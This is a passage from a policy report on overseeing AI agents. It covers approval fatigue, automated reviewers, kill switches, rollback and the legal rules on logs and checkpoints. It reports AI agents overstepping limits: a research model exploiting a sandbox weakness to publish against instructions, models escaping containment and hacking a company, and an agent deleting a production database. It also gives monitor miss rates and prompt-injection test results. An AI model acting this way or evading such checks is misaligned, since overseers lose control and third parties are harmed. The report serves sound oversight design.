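In a legal version of the rule, L would have to include losses to outsiders, such as the people in the upper part of the town. The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous or fatal. For actions that risk such a loss, a stop is reasonable even if the rule doesn't require one.

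The easiest number to overestimate is d.

### How often do reviewers catch a dangerous command?

For most of its history, Claude Code asked users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of commands.

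Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

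That decline illustrates approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, may account for some of it, though the experiment did not separate the causes. The testers may also not have cared much, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing was at stake. A shift supervisor who would have to explain why a town lost its water might do much better. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing human approval with its own automated reviewer, so an independent replication with people doing their real jobs would be valuable.

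Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company could therefore install checkpoints to comply with a law and still have standing approvals for most of what its agents do.

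Developers have told NIST that they see the same problem. Anthropic warned of "consent fatigue" when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, and argued that a person who must approve every action might as well do the task. Perplexity, an AI search company whose agents have millions of users, also responded to NIST, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted its response as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Bengio and colleagues report that the response calls approval fatigue a core weakness, and that Microsoft wants people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions. All three companies sell agents that are more attractive when they interrupt less, but the experiment suggests that their complaint is justified.

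Attackers may also tire reviewers on purpose, or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Google DeepMind researchers anticipate both kinds of attack in work cited by Bengio and colleagues. One precaution is a cap on requests, after which the gateway pauses the agent instead of asking again.

### What a lower d does to the rule

With p still at 0.1% and c at $15, the expected benefit of a stop changes as follows:

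| Chance that review catches the problem (d) | Possible loss of $2,000 | Possible loss of $100,000 | Possible loss of $500,000 | Smallest loss worth a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (assumed above) | $1.20 | $60 | $300 | $25,000 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | $0.34 | $17 | $85 | About $88,000 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $0.27 | $13.60 | $68 | About $110,000 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $0.10 | $5 | $25 | $300,000 |

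If a reviewer catches 60% of problems, a stop before the $100,000 action is worth four times its cost. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it is no longer worth having. A stop before the $500,000 action is still worth its cost at a 5% catch rate, but it does little good, because it reduces the expected loss only from $500 to $475. A reviewer who catches 60% of problems would reduce that loss to $200.

A low d is therefore a reason to improve the review or take the power away from the agent, not a reason to let the agent carry on. Sometimes a ban is plainly better. Switching off Pump 3 saves $1,080 a month, but if an outage would cost the town $1 million, the saving is not worth it once the shutdown raises that month's chance of an outage by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

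The rule also treats each stop separately, although they all draw on the same person's attention. Suppose one command in a supervisor's queue would certainly cause a $500,000 loss if approved. At the testers' rates, a supervisor who sees it early in the shift prevents an average of $85,000 of that loss, but one who sees it after 50 trivial requests prevents only $25,000. The trivial requests therefore add an average of $60,000 to the loss, far more than the cost of the time spent answering them. A law that required approval for every action could make the most dangerous ones less safe.

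### Fewer stops at better moments

An agent can ask for approval less often if it presents its whole plan before it starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The figures are not directly comparable, since people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they show that users think about plans. Anthropic points out that plan approval works only while plans are short enough to read. The agent may also depart from the plan, so the gateway should compare each command with the approved plan and stop the agent if they differ.

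Batch review suits actions that can wait, but not commands that have to run within seconds. An agent might prepare 200 refunds of $18 during the day and hold them until a clerk checks the list at the end of the day. The clerk can spend ten minutes on the $3,600 of refunds and may notice that 30 of them go to the same account, which would be hard to see when approving them one at a time.

Agents can also ask for help. According to Anthropic's submission, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. These questions tend to come when there is a decision to make, so they probably get more attention than routine prompts. But an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. The pump scheduler's trace, for example, shows no sign of doubt.

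Operators also need to know how well their reviewers perform. IMDA suggests tracking how often each reviewer refuses or edits a request, how quickly they answer, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. The log already contains this information, but a low refusal rate can mean either a careless reviewer or a reliable agent. Operators can measure d directly by planting dangerous requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. If supervisors caught 30 out of 50, the utility could estimate d at 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

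### Can another model do the reviewing?

Anthropic began making automated review the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Its "auto mode" works in stages:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which are easy to reverse.
2. A fast filter checks everything else and answers only yes or no. It leans towards blocking.
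3. If the filter objects, the reviewing model thinks the action through and makes the final decision.
4. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If no person is available, the program ends.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, because Anthropic did not want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. In testing, it performed worse when it saw the commentary and the results of earlier commands. Monitors usually do better with access to a reasoning trace, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two systems have different jobs. The reviewer checks whether the user authorised an action, and a persuasive excuse makes that harder to judge. A monitor that reads reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look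 innocent. Anthropic regards the two as complementary.

In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary commands. Adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

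In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the utility's manager asked for a 5% saving but had not agreed to run the station without a standby pump.

A later version of the reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the total to just 943, and the human review would have taken a great deal of time.

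Outside tests are useful but need careful reading. Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the perfect score is mostly evidence about the models rather than the reviewer.

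The economic case for automated review is strong. If a check costs one cent and catches 89% of problems, the stopping rule justifies it whenever the possible loss exceeds about $11. The threshold for the human reviewer in the first example was $25,000. An operator can therefore check nearly every consequential action automatically and have people review only a few. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sound advice if they review more carefully than the testers did.

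Checking commands one at a time can also miss violations that develop over many steps. OpenAI describes a research model that it had told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox before publishing. Many of the steps in such an hour might look harmless individually, so a reviewer also needs to see the sequence and compare it with the original request.

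### Can an agent earn more freedom?

Bengio and colleagues recommend graduated autonomy, in which an operator relaxes approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Most organisations treat new employees this way, and it would reduce approval fatigue. But it takes a lot of evidence to show that a rare failure is rare enough.

After n runs without harm, one can be 95% confident that the chance of harm per run is below about 3/n. With d at 60% and c at $15, a stop before a $500,000 action remains worthwhile until p falls below 1 in 20,000. Showing that p is this low would take about 60,000 clean runs, or 164 years at one run a day. For a $30,000 action, 3,600 clean runs would be enough, which would take about a year at ten runs a day.

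Earned autonomy is therefore reasonable for frequent actions with moderate losses, but a bad idea for rare and dangerous ones. The count of clean runs should restart when the developer replaces the model, because those runs only show how the old model behaved. The runs also have to resemble future work. If an agent scheduled three pumps safely for a year while all of them were in service, that shows little about what it will do when one is out for repair.

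People seem to change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Bengio and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. This change is encouraging if somebody is watching the agent. If the agent works overnight with nobody watching, the change only makes oversight depend on the means of stopping the agent instead of on checkpoints.

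### Stopping an agent that is already running

Bengio and colleagues define interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through controls the agent cannot tamper with. The controls therefore have to run outside the agent, with separate permissions.

Operators can restrict an agent in stages before shutting it down completely. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" proposed in IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which starts by slowing an agent's tool calls, then cuts off sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent kill switch. The milder steps cause little disruption if the alarm turns out to be false, so staff may be more willing to use them early.

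OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a much larger central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, explains how. A monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job it wants to stop. The next time that job asks for output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from temporary copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it is working again.

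This last feature is the most useful one for a legal standard, because an agent gains nothing by attacking such a switch. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in a September incident, which made clear the need for something sturdier. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and the company says it has other ways to take its public services offline.

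Thirty-five seconds is quick for a person, but at the speed of the model calls in Kodathala's gateway tests, an agent could act about 3 to 30 more times before the halt took effect. Cutting off the model also doesn't stop a command that is already running, such as a script deleting files. An operator also needs a way to end those processes and cancel the agent's passwords.

A sudden halt can itself be dangerous. If the pump scheduler has stopped one pump and is about to start another when its model stops responding, the town may lose water pressure. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when reviewers are unreachable, which is right for most commands but wrong for an emergency start. The operator of such equipment has to define a safe state in advance and have ordinary control software take over and maintain it.

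### What rollback can undo

Stopping an agent leaves its earlier actions in place. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing them. They also describe a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into bundles that the operator can reverse as a unit. If an agent creates a customer account, adds an order and reserves stock, undoing only the order would leave the account and the stock reservation in place.

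Good rollback can replace some checkpoints because it lowers L. Suppose deleting a database would cost a company $500,000, but hourly backups reduce the loss to $20,000 of repeated work. If the other figures stay the same, the benefit of a stop falls from $300 to $12, less than the cost of the review. The company could then let the agent proceed and rely on the backups, provided it has practised restoring them and the agent has no permission to delete them.

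An operator can make some actions reversible for a while. It could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or payments until the end of the day, so that monitors and people have time to cancel them. This takes far less attention than approving each one, although an error that nobody notices in time still goes through.

Other actions cannot be undone. A bank may recover a mistaken payment from an honest recipient but not from a thief who has already moved the money. People who copied a leaked file still know what it contained after the file is deleted. Restarting Pump 3 brings the water back after forty minutes, but doesn't help a hospital that needed it in the meantime. The operator has to either put such actions behind a checkpoint with a reviewer who has passed a test or not let the agent take them.

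## What do existing laws and standards require?

No single law sets out which records the water utility's agent must leave or where it must stop for approval. The requirements depend on the country, the industry and the agent's job. Most of the relevant rules were written before agents were common, and they call for event logs far more often than for approval before an action. None of the rules described here expressly requires anyone to keep a model's raw reasoning.

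The texts also differ in how binding they are. A statute or regulation binds everyone within its scope, and breaking it can lead to a fine. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law refers to it, though following one is often the easiest way to show compliance with the law. Codes of practice and official guidance are advice, but a regulator or court may consult them when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

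### When an agent counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding text. It has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

The Act's duties on logs and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can become one in two ways:

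- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. Lifts and medical devices are examples.
- It does one of the jobs listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person is creditworthy.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

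The Act therefore sorts agents mainly by their job rather than by how much damage they could do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent to the rules they trigger. Recruitment agents are high-risk, but customer-service agents that pay refunds and coding agents that write and deploy software ordinarily are not. Both still face lighter transparency duties and other EU laws. The coding agent that deleted a company's production database in April would probably have fallen outside the high-risk rules, however much the deletion cost.

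The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes critical infrastructure, but only where the AI is meant to be a safety component, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which narrowed that term to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, with no bearing on safety. The term still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

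The pump scheduler could fall on either side of this line. Its purpose is to save electricity, which looks like performance optimisation, but it can switch off the standby pump, which could endanger a hospital by leaving it without water. The utility's lawyers could reply that Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and that nobody intended the scheduler to be one. The argument that the rules don't apply would be much stronger if the scheduler could only move pumping to the night and had no control over the standby pump. Limiting an agent's permissions can therefore reduce its operator's legal duties as well as the danger.

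Splitting the work among several agents probably won't help a company avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the commentary *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, the Commission's draft would judge linked agents as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose. But the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

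A deployer can unintentionally take on a developer's duties. The Act calls the company that supplies a system under its own name the "provider". If the utility gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job that the agent's developer did not intend, Article 25 makes the utility the provider. The original developer must then hand over technical documentation and explain known failures. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system, so developers have an obvious reason to include that restriction in their terms.

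### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. None of them would yet apply if the utility had an accident in December 2026, about a year before the first of these dates.

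Older systems get a longer exemption. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to that design. If regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change, an agent whose developer replaces the model every few months could lose the exemption quickly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this would include systems intended for a utility that counts as a public authority.

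The amendments also remove machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must cover logging and human oversight, but need not include the deployers' duties in Article 26. A factory that lets an agent run its machines might therefore have no duty under the AI Act to keep the logs, though the manufacturer would have to build a system that produces them.

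The amended Act includes "agentic AI" in a list of technology codes that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise. The entry imposes no duty on anyone who runs an agent.

### Logs: Articles 12, 19 and 26

Three articles set different requirements for logging. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The log must help people identify when the system could become dangerous or has changed substantially, and support monitoring after sale and during use.

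Article 12 covers what the system can record. Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial law already requires.

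Six months of storage is short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" may require longer storage for a dangerous system, but the company decides what is appropriate.

The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as by their faces). Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a pump scheduler, so a careless reader of Article 12 might accept an entry as vague as "pump command sent". The article also does not mention hash chains, outside copies or any other way of making a log tamper-evident.

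Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. According to Nannini and colleagues, one draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy group, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". In the meantime, the *Records guide* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical, legally non-binding recommendations.

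A regulator might argue that the "events" a system must record include reasoning traces, since a sentence in which an agent plans to exceed its authority helps to identify a risk. But the duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control. The utility may hold the reasoning only in encrypted form, and the model's supplier, which can read it, may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the pump scheduler. The Act requires such suppliers to agree in writing to give a provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, but a supplier could probably leave reasoning traces out of that agreement because no article names them.

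Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fines. For most duties on providers and deployers, the maximum for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For giving misleading information to an authority, it is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to smaller ones. A company with a turnover of €100 million that breached one of these duties could therefore be fined up to €3 million if it qualified as small enough, and up to €15 million if it did not.

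### Information and explanation: Articles 13 and 86

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. This would help the utility's engineers understand how the system works in general, but it doesn't entitle them to the reasoning behind Tuesday's command.

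Article 86, as given on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer relies on a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on that person. The deployer must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right, but the people who lost their water could not, because the article excludes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, among other infrastructure, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* points out.

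artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change it. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk now start in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can exercise this right until then.

Neither article requires anyone to check whether an explanation is true. An employer could ask its recruitment agent why it rejected an applicant and pass on the answer, a self-explanation with all the weaknesses described earlier. The phrase "main elements of the decision" gives the applicant grounds to object if the reasons are wrong, but she would need other evidence to discover the error.

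### Why Article 14 does not require approval for every action

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

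A person may use any of these powers, but none of them requires the system to wait for her before acting. Article 14 also allows oversight to vary with the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The oversight measures can be built into the system, carried out by the deployer, or both. A general rule requiring approval before every action would leave little room for this variation.

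EU law also sets a specific checkpoint for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The requirement does not extend to other systems.

A checkpoint may still be necessary in particular cases. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* reads Article 14 as requiring stronger oversight for more autonomous agents. If an agent can cut off a town's water within seconds, a stop button that somebody has to reach in time is hardly proportionate to the danger, and a provider might find that a person has to approve the command before it runs. The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also calls, where appropriate, for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is close to a description of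 a gateway, a related design. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties.

The Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch problems. A company could teach every reviewer about automation bias, and they could still approve most dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

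A kill switch alone does not meet the requirement to halt in a safe state. The pump scheduler's provider would also have to make sure that the water kept moving after a halt.

### What the Code of Practice asks developers to report

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on companies that build general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to companies whose models have "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it designates the model as having systemic risk.

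A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect" because following one does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Companies may still rely on codes that the Commission has found adequate.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, covering its risks, evaluations and safeguards. It must also report serious incidents involving the model. The first incident report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

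These deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that doesn't read its transcripts misses no deadline. Reporting deadlines therefore work properly only if developers are also required to review their transcripts.

The Code is one of the few official texts that mention reasoning. Its examples of possible safeguards include methods for making a model's chain of thought transparent, which it treats as an emerging technique. It also mentions identifiers and incident monitoring for agents. Developers who sign the Code can choose other safeguards.

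### Do the rules reach agents in internal tests?

The break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing their own models, and the AI Act exempts some testing. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current text, which exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

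The disagreement is mainly about the duties on general-purpose models, since the high-risk duties do not yet apply and hacking tests are not on the high-risk list. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, while some lawyers argued that the exemption meant the law did not cover the tests. Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, dated 4 December, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

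The lawyers have a reasonable case for OpenAI's research model, which had never been on the market. Their case is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers were already using that model. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission, even though the agents attacked a real company. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory, and the agents' escape from a closed test was unplanned. Even if the exemption applies, it covers only the AI Act, so the tests are still subject to other laws, including those against computer crime.

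California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws cover incidents and risk assessments, but neither requires a log of each action an agent takes.

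A second California law, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This makes records more valuable in court, because a company without that defense has more reason to show what its staff allowed the agent to do and what they checked.

### Finance: accurate reasons and protected records

Finance is the best example of how older rules apply to AI agents, because lenders and brokers have long had to keep records and explain their decisions.

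Under Regulation B, which implements the credit law, the principal reasons that a US lender has to give a rejected applicant must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In a September 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders that use AI not to tick reasons on the standard sample form unless those reasons were specific and accurate. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* reports that the bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. But the accuracy requirement is in Regulation B itself, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

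This is close to a legal requirement that the stated reasons be faithful. A lender does not comply if the reason it sends played no part in the refusal, so it would be unwise to copy the reason from the agent's trace, which may not show what affected the decision. The lender needs evidence of what did, such as repeated runs with one factor changed.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* also describes a company that used a group of agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system resolved about four in five cases on the same day, where manual processing had taken several days. But internal auditors and staff watching the live system found faults that security testing had missed. An outdated policy had stayed in the agents' document store, so they kept asking customers for proof they no longer needed to give. The logs included the agents' tool calls,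 but nobody could match them to applicants' cases. The company had to start recording messages between agents and tying every record to a case number.

An attacker could cause a subtler breach by hiding an instruction in an applicant's documents. If the instruction changes the credit decision, the reasons the lender gives may not be the real ones. The lender would then have sent an inaccurate notice, even if it never detected the attack.

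Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application and other recorded information they used to evaluate it, generally for 25 months in consumer cases. That is more than four times the EU's minimum for logs. A consumer's lawyer could plausibly argue that an agent's written reasoning is information used in the evaluation, so the lender must keep it. But the regulation does not mention reasoning traces, and a lender that received only a summary would have only the summary to keep.

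Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission comes much closer than Article 12 to requiring a tamper-evident audit trail. Brokers must store the records it covers either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that keeps a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including who made it. The rule applies to listed kinds of record, such as orders and business communications, so it covers an agent's log only if the log contains them.

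In its guidance for 2026, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggests that firms consider how to track what an AI agent does and where a person should be involved, but leaves those decisions to them.

In April 2026 three US agencies, including the Federal Reserve, replaced their main guidance for banks on the risks of relying on models. The new version, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to cover them under their general risk management. Canada's Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will apply from 1 May 2027, does cover AI and machine learning. Banks and insurers will have to list their models, rate the risk of each, document them and monitor how they perform.

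The Canadian approach is better suited to agents, since novelty is a reason to watch a system more closely. But E-23 is mainly about the models themselves, so a bank could have a complete inventory and a careful risk rating for its payment agent and still be unable to show who approved a particular payment.

### Guidance in Asia and from security agencies

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This general rule covers many companies that run agents, but a network log may show only that an agent contacted a server, not what it was trying to do.

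Some of China's more specific texts on agents are advisory. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes the principle that AI should stay under human control. In March 2026 CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned about the open-source agent OpenClaw. Its recommendations included isolating the agent, protecting its passwords and keeping full operation logs for audit.

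Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which sets out four triggers for human approval, is also voluntary. It is more detailed on checkpoints than the AI Act, probably because it isn't binding. Companies can adapt the triggers where they would cause too many stops, whereas a statute with the same wording would bind them until lawmakers changed it.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States and allied countries, encourages organisations to start with low-risk tasks, restrict what agents can access and keep people responsible for them. In the United States, NIST has published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate ways to identify agents, authorise what they do and link each logged action to that authority. If the project leads to a standard, a statute could refer to it instead of defining the log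 fields itself.

Bengio and colleagues write that governance mechanisms for agents are "only just beginning to emerge", and that some practices are much more mature than others. Practices for groups of agents and for the many suppliers behind a single agent are the least settled.

### Which parts of the duty already exist?

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Action log | Reasoning trace | Checkpoint |
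|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, kept for at least six months | Not mentioned | Only for remote biometric identification. Other systems need oversight and a way to stop. |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody by law. Developers of the most capable models can sign it. | Incident reports instead | An example of an emerging safeguard | Not required |
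| US Regulation B | Lenders | Information used in a credit decision, generally for 25 months | Not mentioned, but stated reasons must be accurate | Not required |
| US Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Listed business records, protected against hidden changes | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions, through supervision, from May 2027 | Model documentation and monitoring | Not required | No general rule |
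| California's frontier AI law | Large developers | Incident reports instead | Not required | Not required |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs for at least six months | Not required | Not required |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Recommended | Not required | Recommended for four kinds of action |

Logs are the most widely required of these measures, but the rules differ on what logs must contain and seldom require protection against tampering. Newer AI laws and standards often include human oversight, usually as a power to intervene. Binding requirements to wait for human approval are rare, and the EU's clearest example applies to identifying people, not to operating equipment or moving money.

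The rules may omit reasoning traces partly because of when they were written. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and most of the financial rules are far older. Timing doesn't explain why lawmakers left Article 12 unchanged in the July 2026 amendments, when they could have added reasoning traces. Their stated aim was to simplify the Act, and a new record-keeping duty would not have done that.

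Those amendments did create one power that could cover raw traces. The European Union gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. For these systems, the office can order a company to explain how its system works and to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance, which could well include raw reasoning. The power does not extend to safety components in critical infrastructure, so it would not help with the water utility. It also applies only from the date of the order, so a company that deletes its traces after a week would have only the previous week's traces to retain.

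## Who could enforce the duty, and how?

The law has to specify which company must provide which records before anyone can enforce the duty. Suppose a regulator asks the water utility for every record behind the decision to switch off Pump 3. The utility has the command log and the supervisor's approval in its own files, but it has to get the raw reasoning from an AI company that probably knows nothing about the pumping station.

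### Who holds what

Four parties usually stand behind an agent:

| Party | In the pump example | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company whose model plans the schedule | The raw reasoning trace and the model version | What a command did to the pumps |
| Agent developer | The software firm that sells the pump scheduler | The gateway, the log fields and the approval screen | The raw trace |
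| Deployer | The utility | Permissions, stopping rules and supervisors | The raw trace |
| Platform | The cloud company whose servers run the agent | The machines, network records and the power to close an account | Why the agent sent a command |

One company can fill several of these roles. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see where people use it. HubSpot, a business software company, by contrast, supplies templates from which its customers build their own agents, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. In such cases, neither the seller nor the customer can see into the other's part or fully control it. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU law similarly regulates a general-purpose model and an agent built on it separately, and the two may belong to different companies with different duties.

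A law could make the deployer responsible for the whole audit trail and let it pass the duties on through its contracts. That would work reasonably well for action logs, because a utility can refuse to buy a pump scheduler that doesn't keep them. It would fail for reasoning traces, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and a utility with a $90,000 electricity bill has too little bargaining power to get special terms from their developers. If the law required the utility to keep raw traces anyway, it would have to switch to an open-weight model or give up the agent.

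The duty to preserve raw traces should therefore fall on the model developer. Concentration among developers weakens the utility's bargaining position but makes a regulator's job easier, since an order to three companies would cover most of the prominent agents.

### What developers disclose

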